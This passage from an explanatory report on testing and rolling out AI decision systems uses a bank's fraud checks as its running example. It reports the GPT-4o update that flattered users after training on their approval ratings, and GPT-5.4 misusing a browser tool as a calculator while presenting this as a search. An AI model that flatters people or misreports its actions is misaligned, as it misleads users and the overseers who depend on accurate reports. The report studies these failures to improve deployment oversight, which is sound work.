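Matching depends on the logged actions having been chosen at random. The bank's old system always makes the same decision on the same payment, so matching would keep the 997,500 payments on which the two systems agree and discard the 2,500 on which they differ, which are the ones the test is meant to assess. The bank can fix this by randomising some decisions before the replay and recording the probability of each action. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that favouring the actions that seem best when setting these probabilities makes the estimates less noisy but risks leaving out actions that a future system would take.

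If the bank can't randomise, it can limit the new system to decisions for which it has evidence. Sachdeva and colleagues found this kind of limit particularly effective when they compared it with banning untried actions outright and with predicting their results. An action that is new to the bank, such as sending the customer a text message before releasing a payment, has no history. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) counts such actions among the hardest cases, and the bank will probably have to try the message on a few real customers.

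### Models that already know what happened

A language model can itself cause look-ahead leakage, even if the testers have rebuilt the data perfectly. A model whose training text runs to 2024 has processed many articles about Nvidia's rise in 2023. If a tester asks it to trade Nvidia shares as of January 2023, it may buy because of those articles, regardless of the market data it receives.

Researchers test for this by comparing results before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. It compared a period in 2021 with one in 2024 in which the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their returns relative to risk were 51% to 62% lower. When the researchers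 altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received for past dates, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, which suggests that many of the predictions did not depend on those inputs.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) made a similar comparison with five large technology shares, which gained about 25% in each period. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from holding the shares, in percentage points.

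| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| Pitinf-Large, a model with a January 2020 cutoff | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 |

The two standard models lost most of their advantage once the test moved past their training data, while the model trained only on data from before both periods did not. Memorized data may not explain the whole drop. Random trades, which can't benefit from memorization, also did 10 points worse in 2024. The test covered only five shares and two half-years, so part of DeepSeek's 22-point fall could reflect a harder period for active trading.

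Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the memory directly. As a model writes its answer, they also run it with a prompt designed to bring out what it knows about that share on that date, then subtract that run's influence. For the model Qwen2.5-14B, this cut the average return on five well-known shares from 2010 to 2020 by 45%, and by 78% for Nvidia. Its returns in 2025, after the training cutoff, barely changed. The correction is partial, and nobody can check it against what the model actually remembers, so these percentages don't measure how much of the return came from leakage.

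Hiding names and dates, which the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes as trading "blindfolded", is a more obvious remedy but an unreliable one. *MemTrial* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, with the dates hidden, still beat an equal split between assets by 0.13 percentage points per month on a measure of investor utility for the period before its cutoff, and trailed it by 0.10 afterwards. Li, Wang and Ma compared 11 models' performance rankings for 2010 to 2020 with their rankings for 2025. The correlation was 0.78 with no correction, 0.55 when they hid the names, 0.48 when they told the models more firmly not to use later knowledge, and 0.85 with their own method.

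Language models may still have some skill at forecasting. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model's forecasts of company investment still had predictive value after the cutoff, although the part linked to memory disappeared. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found that portfolios based on models' readings of analysts' reports did better after the cutoff than over the full sample.

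The most reliable remedy is to test only on events after the model's training cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts of economic figures before their release, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. But a recent model has only a few months of events after its cutoff, too few to judge most trading strategies. The firm could instead test a model trained only on text up to a chosen date, such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026), though the results would then apply to that model and not to a more capable one that the firm may want to use. The bank's payments are less exposed to this problem because individual payments do not appear in public text, but a model's training data may still include reports of a scam that nobody had identified on the day being replayed.

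### The best of many attempts

A test is no longer fair if a team repeats it until something passes. This effect is easiest to calculate for trading strategies, which investors often compare by Sharpe ratio. The ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return. An annual ratio above 1 is good, and above 2 is excellent.

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over *T* years varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 1 for one year of data. If a researcher tests several independent strategies of this kind on one year of data, the expected best ratio is the expected maximum of the same number of draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.5 for 10 strategies, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A ratio of 3.2 would look excellent, even though the strategy has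 no skill. Using more years of data reduces the expected best ratio only slowly. With five years, the best of the 1,000 would still average about 1.4.

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data should expect at least one to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. An AI agent can try that many versions in an afternoon.

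In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado offer a correction. Instead of asking whether a strategy's ratio is above zero, they ask whether it is above the best ratio that luck would produce in that number of attempts. In simplified form, the test is

z = (S − S₀) · √T

where *S* is the strategy's annual ratio and S₀ is the expected best by luck, which depends on the number of attempts and on how widely their results vary. The full version also allows for lopsided returns and frequent extreme losses. Take a strategy with a ratio of 2 over one year. If it was the only one the researcher tried, *z* is 2 and the confidence that it beats luck is about 98%. If it was the best of 10, confidence falls to about two-thirds. For the best of 100 it is about 30%, and for the best of 1,000 about 11%.

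The correction works only if the researcher counts every attempt, including those that colleagues abandoned. Variants of one idea count as fewer independent attempts than their total number, and estimating how many takes some judgement. The simplest protection is data that nobody has used, like the separate final period in QuantHarness.

Fraud systems have the same problem. In the bank's replay, the new system caught eight more frauds than the old one, and the systems disagreed on 32. Suppose the team had tested 20 versions, none of them truly better than the old system, with independent results and about 32 disagreements each. The best version would appear to catch about 11 more frauds than the old system by chance, so a gain of eight would not be evidence that the new system was better. The bank should withhold at least one recent month of data from the team for a final test. If the system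 fails that test and the team changes it, the bank should test it again on a new month.

### Markets and fraudsters respond

A replay leaves the rest of the market's history unchanged, but an order in a live market changes the price. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 2,000 at $10.02 and 5,000 more at $10.05. A backtest that fills every order at the latest price, $10.00, would buy 5,000 shares for $50,000. In the live market, the same order would use up the two cheaper offers and cost $50,140, or 0.28% more. A strategy with an expected profit of 0.2% per trade would lose money.

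Testers can account for part of a large order's effect on the price by working through the recorded offers and adding realistic costs, but they can't tell how other traders would have reacted to the order, because the recorded traders never saw it. A common rule of thumb is that the price moves in proportion to the square root of the order's size. Under this rule, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far, and the total cost of that movement is eight times as high, so a strategy that makes money with $1 million may fail with $100 million.

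Fraudsters deliberately adapt to the systems that check their payments. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes fraudsters testing stolen cards with payments of a couple of dollars or less, then trying larger amounts if nobody stops them. They can look for gaps in a new fraud system in a similar way. If the bank's new system rarely holds payments under £50, the replay may show only a few small losses, because criminals had no reason to keep their payments that small when the past payments were made. Once they find the gap, they can split a £1,000 theft into 21 payments. Replaying altered versions of past frauds can reveal some of these gaps before criminals find them.

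Conditions also change without anyone reacting to the system. One of the simple rules in Benhenda's comparison bought the shares that had recently done worst. It trailed simply holding all five shares by 4.6 points in 2021 and by 15.4 points in 2024, although the shares gained about the same in both periods. The rule had no memory, and its trades were far too small to move prices. A single replay period would have been a poor guide to its risk, so testers should include several, with at least one that went badly for the old system. Even then, next year may be unlike anything in the past, and the bank needs live stages to find out.

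### What a replay can still establish

A replay is most reliable when the tester can judge a decision without knowing what would have happened next, as with fixed rules. If the bank must never release a payment to someone on its list of known fraudsters, one such release in the replay is a failure, no matter what happened to the money. The same is true of an order above a trading limit or a loan decision that uses forbidden information. In QuantHarness, a strategy that fails such checks cannot proceed, however good its financial results are.

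Replays are also good at finding regressions, which are cases that the old system handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The 12 known frauds that only the old system held are regressions, and engineers can examine each one without estimating anything. Often the cause is ordinary, such as a missing input or an amount in the wrong currency. A system that does badly overall in a replay is unlikely to do well in live use, because leakage, repeated testing and unrealistically cheap trades usually make a system look better than it is.

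A system that never breaks a fixed rule in a replay may still break it in live use. If it breaks the rule in none of *n* independent cases, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Only payments that could have broken the rule count toward *n*. If a replay of 90 million payments includes just 300 to people on the list of known fraudsters, the system could still release as many as 1% of such payments, whereas counting all 90 million would give a limit of one in 30 million. The bank can narrow this uncertainty by adding several thousand invented payments to listed people, because the correct decision on each is already known.

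## How does a system move from observing to deciding?

Replay testing shows how the new system would have handled recorded payments, but not whether it can handle live data or how customers and fraudsters will respond to its decisions. The bank can find out in four stages: shadow mode, recommendations that staff approve, a limited live release and full release. Each stage exposes customers to more of the system's mistakes, so the bank has to decide how much exposure to allow and what evidence justifies the next step.

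### What each stage reveals

In shadow mode, the new system processes live payments, but only the old system's decisions take effect. This exposes problems that don't show up in archived data. A customer's spending total may arrive two seconds late, or the company that supplies device data may go offline for ten minutes. If the payment service allowed 200 milliseconds for a decision and the new system took longer on 1% of a million daily payments, the bank would need a fallback for 10,000 payments a day, such as using the old system's decision.

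Shadow mode carries little risk as long as the new system can't act, but that also prevents it from showing what the system's actions would lead to. If the new system would hold a payment that the old one releases, nobody learns whether the customer would have complained. Agents reach this limit sooner than fraud models do. When an agent in shadow mode needs to ask the customer a question, it gets no answer, just as in a replay, and the rest of its run is of little use.

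At the next stage, the system recommends and a member of staff decides. Reviewing all 4,500 recommended holds at five minutes each would take 375 hours a day, or about 54 people on seven-hour shifts, so the bank would probably send reviewers a few hundred at random and leave the rest to the old system. Reviewers can find out things that no database contains, such as that the suspicious new payee is the customer's landlord. They should also see some payments that the new system would release, since otherwise they can catch only mistaken holds. Reviewers may start approving recommendations out of habit, in which case a high approval rate is weak evidence of accuracy. The bank can easily check for this by asking them to decide some cases before they see the recommendation.

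In a limited live release, decisions take effect without approval for the first time. The bank learns whether customers complain or abandon their payments, whether the call centre can cope and whether fraudsters find gaps. This works only if the new system handles real cases. Before its losses in 2012, Knight Capital installed its new software on a few servers at a time, but this did not limit its exposure once trading began.

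New problems can still appear after full release. While the new system decides 1% of payments, fraudsters rarely meet it and have little reason to study it. Once it decides nearly all of them, fraudsters have good reason to work hard to find even a single gap. The bank can keep a random 1% of payments on the old system for a few months for comparison. If fraud rises in both groups, the cause is probably not the new system.

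Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose a similar set of stages for AI agents that help release software. An agent begins by only making recommendations. After reaching 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations, it may act with human approval. After 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions, it may act alone within limits, such as rolling back a new version that handles up to 20% of traffic. After 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments, it may act freely, subject to a kill switch and continuous audit.

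Having any numbers helps, but these samples are too small for high-stakes decisions. An agent that is right only 75% of the time would pass the first test about one time in ten. A hundred deployments without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 3%.

### Capping the exposure

The simplest cap is on the share of cases. At 1%, the new system decides 10,000 payments a day, but one of them might be a £2 million house purchase, so the bank also needs a cap on value, say £500 per payment. The bank may also exclude some types of customer, such as businesses paying wages or people whom staff have recorded as vulnerable. But the release produces no evidence about the customers it excludes, so good results on small personal payments don't justify using the system for payrolls, which need their own limited release.

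A cap on total loss is harder to apply because many fraud losses come to light weeks later. The bank can cap potential losses instead. In the replay, the new system released 1,500 payments a day that the old one held, so at 1% it would release about 15. If these average £200, they put £3,000 a day at risk. The bank could set a limit of £10,000 a day, after which the old system takes over. This requires the old system to keep scoring the payments the new system handles, without acting on them.

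Wrongful holds need a cap as well. The new system should hold about 45 of its 10,000 payments a day. If a fault made it hold 5% of them, a limit of 100 holds would return control to the old system in about five hours, without anyone having to notice the fault.

A lender should cap the total amount outstanding, because exposure accumulates and a daily cap can be misleading. Suppose a new system handles 20 applications a day and approves half, for £5,000 each, so it lends £50,000 a day. It takes about four months before any of these loans can count as in default, and by then the lender has made 1,200 of them, worth £6 million.

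Agents need further limits. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests restricting which tools an agent may use in a limited release, how many calls it may make, which data it may see and how long it may run. For agents that change records or set off actions elsewhere, he considers shadow mode or human approval potentially more suitable than live execution. He also rules out an agent that modifies itself during the trial, since it would no longer be the system that passed the earlier tests. (EU law already requires firms to set limits on new trading algorithms when they first deploy them.)

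### Champion and challenger

A limited release also lets the bank compare the old system, the champion, with the new one, the challenger. The comparison is fair only if the bank assigns cases to the two systems at random. If staff give the challenger the payments that look simple, it will appear to hold fewer genuine payments even if it is no better. Any cap must also apply to both systems in the comparison, so if the challenger decides only payments under £500, the bank should compare it with the champion's results in the same range.

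Randomly assigning customers to the two systems is usually better than assigning individual payments. A customer whose payment the challenger holds may try again five minutes later, and if the champion then lets the payment through, the bank can't attribute the result to either system alone. Keeping each customer with one system avoids this, but one customer's payments resemble each other, so the bank needs more payments for the same certainty. Even with random assignment, fraudsters whom the challenger stops may move on to accounts that the champion protects, which makes the champion look worse than it would working alone.

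When the new system handles only a small share of cases, the bank also needs longer to learn whether it is better. In the replay, the old system caught 72% of frauds and the new one 80%. If that difference is real, and one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level depends heavily on how the bank splits payments between the two systems.

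| Challenger's share | Frauds it meets per day | Frauds needed | Days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1 | about 200 | about 200 |
| 10% | 10 | about 220 | about 22 |
| 50% | 50 | about 440 | about 9 |

A 1% release is therefore good for finding large faults but nearly useless for measuring fraud detection. The bank can measure that more easily in shadow mode, where both systems score the same payments, and a week of disagreements like those in the replay would be enough. It still needs the live comparison to measure complaints, abandoned payments and other effects of actually holding payments.

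### How many cases a gate needs

Some errors are so serious that the bank wants to see none before it widens the release. Suppose the new system might occasionally score a payment using another customer's data, and an automatic check detects this immediately. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. The 3/*n* limit for replays comes from the same calculation. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs 30,000 payments without an error.

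| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Bank, 10,000 payments a day | Lender, 20 applications a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 1,500 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 41 years |

The bank reaches 30,000 payments in three days at a 1% share, whereas the lender would need more than four years. Such a lender can run thousands of invented applications through the system to test for errors that don't depend on repayment. For errors that do, it has to accept a looser bound and keep the loans small, or leave the final decision with a person.

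Three days isn't really long enough for the bank either. The formula assumes that cases are independent and typical, but a three-day run can miss a fault that appears only on payday or at the end of the month. The gate should require a minimum period as well as a minimum number of cases.

A gate that allows no errors can also reject good systems. Suppose a system's true error rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the bank's limit of 1 in 10,000. It has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 payments without an error. The bank could instead allow up to three errors in 77,500 payments. This gives the same confidence that the error rate is within the limit, and the system would pass 74% of the time, but the trial would take eight days instead of three.

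A complete gate for moving from 1% to 10% might therefore require 30 days of live decisions, at most three data mix-ups per 77,500 payments, at most 50 holds per 10,000 payments and a maximum hold rate for each customer group. It should also name the person who can refuse the move even if the system meets every numerical requirement.

### Late outcomes and repeated looks

After 30 days at 1%, the challenger has handled 300,000 payments, including about 30 frauds. Suppose it caught 24 and missed six, but customers have so far reported only three of the six. It then appears to have caught 24 of 27, or 89%, when it actually caught 24 of 30, or 80%. Unreported fraud inflates the champion's rate for the same 30 days too. The champion catches 72 of every 100 frauds and misses 28, but customers have reported only 14 of those, so it appears to have caught 72 of 86, or 84%. The bank should therefore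 compare the two systems over the same dates, rather than compare the challenger's 89% with the champion's long-run 72%, and wait for most reports before judging either. Until then, it should leave the challenger's share unchanged.

Lenders can't always wait for defaults, so they often have to use an early sign, such as a missed first instalment. They can use old loans to check how well that sign predicted default. But the relationship may change if the new system approves different people, such as borrowers who pay the first few instalments easily and then run out of money.

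Checking the results too often causes a different problem. If the bank tests for a significant difference once, two equally good systems will appear to differ 5% of the time. If it tests after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, they will appear to differ about 19% of the time. To avoid this, the bank can fix a single date for the decision, divide the 5% among the planned tests, or use statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring. Staff should still watch for harm all the time and stop if they see it, because a false alarm only causes a delay.

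The rule of no errors in 30,000 cases is easy to undermine in the same way. A system that makes one error per 10,000 payments has only a 5% chance of passing on a given attempt. But if the team makes a trivial fix after each error and restarts the count, the system will eventually pass. At 10,000 payments a day, this takes 19 days on average, even if none of the fixes lowers the error rate.

### The GPT-4o update

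A gate can have plenty of cases and still fail because it measures the wrong things. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had been through offline tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users.

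The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

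The user trial was a weak check because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those same ratings to the model's training as a reward. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well in a test of whether it pleased them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A bank would make a similar mistake if it trained a fraud system to avoid complaints and then promoted it because complaints had fallen.

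Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even on the basis of proxy measures or testers' impressions. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The agreement between the two kinds of test is reassuring, but both measured a fault that the company already knew about.

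OpenAI now looks for unknown faults by replaying recent conversations through a new model before release, as its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes. Staff remove the old model's last response, let the new model write its own and search the results for bad behaviour. They also forecast how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur in live use, then check the forecasts after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

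In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live data. Across the releases they studied, they compared replay testing with an older test built from prompts that had previously provoked bad behaviour. In 13 cases where the live rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older test seven times.

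However, the replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses in which the model would misuse a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search, but the actual figure was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments, the kind of problem that shadow mode exposes. A bank could also write down a forecast before each stage. If it expects 45 holds a day and gets 80, it learns that its tests are unreliable, even if 80 is within the cap.

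### Adopting updates with a biased evaluator

The GPT-4o update was a single release, and people decided whether to ship it. Some agents now propose changes, perhaps dozens, to their own instructions, memory or tools, and an automated evaluator scores each one. Lonkar examines what happens when that evaluator scores new versions too highly.

His rule requires the agent's operator to freeze each update and test it on fresh cases that played no part in its development. The operator also takes a separate calibration sample and scores it twice, once with the everyday evaluator and once with a more trustworthy procedure, such as human experts who don't know which version they are judging. The rule then calculates a cautious estimate of the true improvement:

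L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here *d* is the average improvement on *n* fresh cases according to the everyday evaluator, and *w* is the average amount by which it overstated the improvement on *m* calibration cases. Each case gets a score between 0 and 1. The two square roots allow for sampling error, and *e* and *c* are the accepted chances of error. Both shrink with every update the agent proposes, so the chance of ever adopting a bad one stays below 5%, however many it proposes. The operator adopts an update only if *L* exceeds a useful minimum on the main objective and no protected ability falls by more than a set tolerance.

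Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation with 3,000 campaigns for each combination of settings. Each campaign had ten updates, each equally likely to be good (a true improvement of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10). The minimum improvement was 0.05. He compared his rule with a naive one that allowed for sampling error but not for evaluator error.

When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, the naive rule adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. With ten updates per campaign, about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful update, so the rule evidently failed almost every time it could. It failed because a loss of 0.10 plus a bias of 0.25 looks like a gain of 0.15. When the bias was 0.10 or zero, the naive rule adopted no harmful updates because none appeared to be an improvement. The simulation shows how suddenly a gate can fail once the bias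 is large enough, but not how often real evaluators are that biased.

The stricter rule adopted no harmful updates at any of the three levels of bias. But with 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, while the naive rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 cases, the stricter rule accepted them all too. The simulation probably exaggerates how many cases the stricter rule needs, because it made the two evaluators disagree as much as the scale allows on every calibration case. Even so, the rule requires a lot of expert judgement for each proposed change.

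The calibration cases also have to resemble the cases the evaluator will judge. In another run, the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25 on the fresh cases but by only 0.05 on the calibration sample, and the stricter rule adopted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. A bank could make this mistake by calibrating its evaluator on small card payments and then relying on it for business transfers.

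Lonkar adds a safeguard against gradual decline. If the bank lets each version miss one more fraud in 100 than the last, in return for fewer holds, then after ten updates it could be missing ten more in 100, even though every update passed its test. He would compare every update with one fixed reference version. Whenever the bank replaced the reference, it would test the new one against the old and add the permitted loss to a running total. All of this is theory and simulation, and he has not tried the rule on a real agent.

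### Widening and narrowing authority

The stages so far move in one direction unless something goes wrong. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting an AI system's authority at every decision. His policy blends the system's recommendation with that of a reference process the firm has already validated:

u = α · u_AI + (1 − α) · u_ref

If the AI system recommends putting 60% of a portfolio in shares, the reference process recommends 40% and α is 0.25, the firm puts 45% in shares. The policy chooses α by weighing the expected return against ordinary risk, the distance from the reference, the cost of intervening and a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

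BaR = H · (1 + D) · C

The firm assigns probabilities to the possible states of the market and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. *H* measures how uncertain those probabilities are, from 0 to 1, *D* how far they have just moved and *C* the expected loss. Suppose a firm has consistently put the chance of a crisis at 10% and would lose 20% of its money in one. *H* is 0.47, *D* is 0 and *C* is 0.02, so BaR is about 0.009. Bad news then raises the chance to 40%. *H* becomes 0.97, *D* 0.31 and *C* 0.08, and BaR rises roughly elevenfold, to about 0.10. The policy then gives the AI system less weight. Oddly, if the firm became certain of a crisis, *H* and therefore BaR would fall to zero. BaR would no longer restrain the system, although the policy's other penalties would still apply.

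Dixon simulated four kinds of AI system, 500 times each. The table shows average annual returns.

| AI system | Reference only | AI only | Adaptive blend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The blend works like insurance. With the failing system, it limited the worst fall in the portfolio's value to an average of 12.5%, compared with 34.8% for the AI system alone. With the perfect system, it reduced returns by 2.8 percentage points a year. Changing only the AI system's stated confidence did not change the policy's decisions, which is sensible because a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

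In a comparison with five simpler rules, the policy got the best governance score for three of four kinds of AI system, but that score measures roughly what the policy is designed to maximise. On return relative to risk, the policy tied for first with a rule based on the AI system's confidence.

A replay on historical market data gave a more troubling result. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI system's evidence, the policy raised the system's average weight from 26% to 76%, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio of the blended portfolio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. He presents the replay as a test of how the policy behaves, not of its profits, but a firm would want to understand why the ratio fell before letting such a formula set anyone's authority.

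A payment can't be partly held, so the bank would have to treat α as the share of payments that the new system decides. The bank might automatically cut that share from 20% to 5% when fraud reports jump or the two systems suddenly disagree more often. Automatic increases are harder to justify because fraud is reported late, which makes early results look better than they are. The bank would do better to make every increase pass a gate.

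## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reproduced?

Approval at a promotion gate covers one exact version of a system, so the bank needs to know what that version consists of and which decisions it made. For example, a customer might complain in June about a payment that the bank held in March. By then, the bank has lowered its threshold, the vendor has withdrawn the language model and the customer's account has changed considerably. With good records, the bank can still reconstruct what happened, but it may be unable to explain why the system held the payment or to rerun the case and check whether the output is the same.

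### What makes up a version

In this example, the bank's new system uses a vendor's language model to score each payment, with the help of bulletins about current scams. Anything that can change a decision is part of the system's version.

| Component | A change that could alter a decision |
|---|---|
| Code | A programmer changes how the system treats a missing field. |
| Model weights, or the vendor's model identifier | The vendor points a general model name to a newer model. |
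| Prompt | Someone adds an instruction to be cautious with new payees. |
| Decision threshold | The bank starts holding payments at 0.88 instead of 0.90. |
| Business rules | The bank exempts payments to the tax office. |
| Input features | "Spending today" begins to include pending card payments. |
| Retrieved documents | A new scam bulletin replaces last month's. |
| Tool definitions and permissions | The system gains the power to release payments as well as hold them. |

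The bank should give the combination of eight parts a single release number, because it tested them together. If each part has just two versions, there are 256 possible combinations, and one of them passed the gate.

Prompts are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary text. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that teams should put prompts under version control and retest them at every model change. The bank should also keep its own copy of its prompts, because a vendor may stop storing them. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers, but in June 2026 it announced that the service would end on 30 November and advised them to move the prompts into their own code.

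If the bank runs an open model itself, it can identify the weights by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. The bank should also record the settings it actually sent to the model. In Khatchadourian's earlier replay study, the logs for Claude models showed a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero, but the requests had left the setting out and the models had run at the vendor's default.

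### The record of one held payment

A decision record for the disputed payment might look like this.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Payment | Reference 4471-0932, £1,840 to a payee added that morning |
| Time of decision | 3 March, 10:14:07 |
| Release | Fraud release 27, with the version of each component |
| Decided by | New system, no fallback |
| Inputs | Spending so far that day: £212, as of 10:14:05. Usual monthly total: £640, refreshed 1 March. Device: not seen before |
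| Retrieved document | Scam bulletin 118, version of 26 February |
| Tool call | Payee checked against the fraud list of 09:00, no match |
| Model request and output | Full prompt and settings as sent; score 0.93, with the model's written reason |
| Threshold and rules | Hold at 0.90 or above; no exemption applied |
| Action | Hold requested, confirmed by the payment software at 10:14:08 |
| Human action | Analyst 27 phoned the customer at 11:02 and released the payment at 11:09 |
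| Outcome | Customer confirmed the payment as genuine; entry added 3 March |

The inputs are stored as values because a replay in June that followed a link to the customer's account would use June's figures instead of the original ones. The score and the action have separate fields because the payment software could fail to carry out a hold. The fallback field shows which decisions were defaults. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software filled in a default such as "quarantine" when it could not find a decision in the model's answer, and the logs did not distinguish these from the model's own decisions.

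If each record takes 5 kilobytes, a million records a day take up about 1.8 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Copying a 200-kilobyte bulletin into every record would raise that to about 75 terabytes. The bank can instead store each version of the bulletin once and put that version's hash in the records. It still has to keep the bulletin itself, because the text can't be recovered from a hash, which can only be used to check whether a document has changed.

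A record can also look complete when it isn't. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had two models run eight small reconciliation tasks three times each, then deleted the first tool call, or every tool call, from copies of the 48 records. Repeated runs still appeared to agree perfectly, because their records all had the same gap. Checking for the tools each task required exposed the gap in only 24 of the 48 records, while comparing the records with a separate log kept by the software that ran the tools exposed it in all 48. The bank can likewise match its decision records against the payment software's own log each night.

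### Reconstructing, rerunning and explaining

| Aim | If output varies between runs | If data sources change | If the vendor retires the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct what happened | Still possible | Possible if the bank stored the values | Still possible |
| Rerun and get the same output | Not guaranteed | Possible with stored inputs | Impossible |
| Explain why | Needs many runs | Possible with stored inputs | Limited to what the bank saved or tested beforehand |

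The bank can answer most complaints by reconstructing the decision. The reconstruction shows what information the system had and that the bank held the payment because the score was above the threshold, but not how much the new payee or the unfamiliar device contributed to the score.

With a conventional fraud model that the bank runs itself, staff can test how each input affected the score by changing one at a time. For example, they might treat the payee as familiar and see how far the score falls. With a language model whose output varies, they would have to run each version of the inputs dozens of times and compare how often each led to a hold.

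The model's written reason is a weak substitute for a record of how the score was produced, because it is more output from the same model and may be inaccurate. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven vendors score 1,946 company earnings calls on measures such as sentiment and clarity. The models ranked the calls similarly on sentiment, but their written justifications had much less in common. Some models cited the same feature of a text to support opposite assessments. The models agreed no more often when they said they were confident, so their stated confidence was no help either.

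### How often the output repeats

As in the replay tests, the same request can produce different text even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the likeliest next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

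Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, report that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from 1,000 identical requests to one large model. Their own study tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical text every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Their conclusion that small models suit regulated work and that the largest does not comply goes too far, because the measure counted any change of wording, 12.5% of 16 is two runs, and the difference may be due as much to how each model was hosted as to its size.

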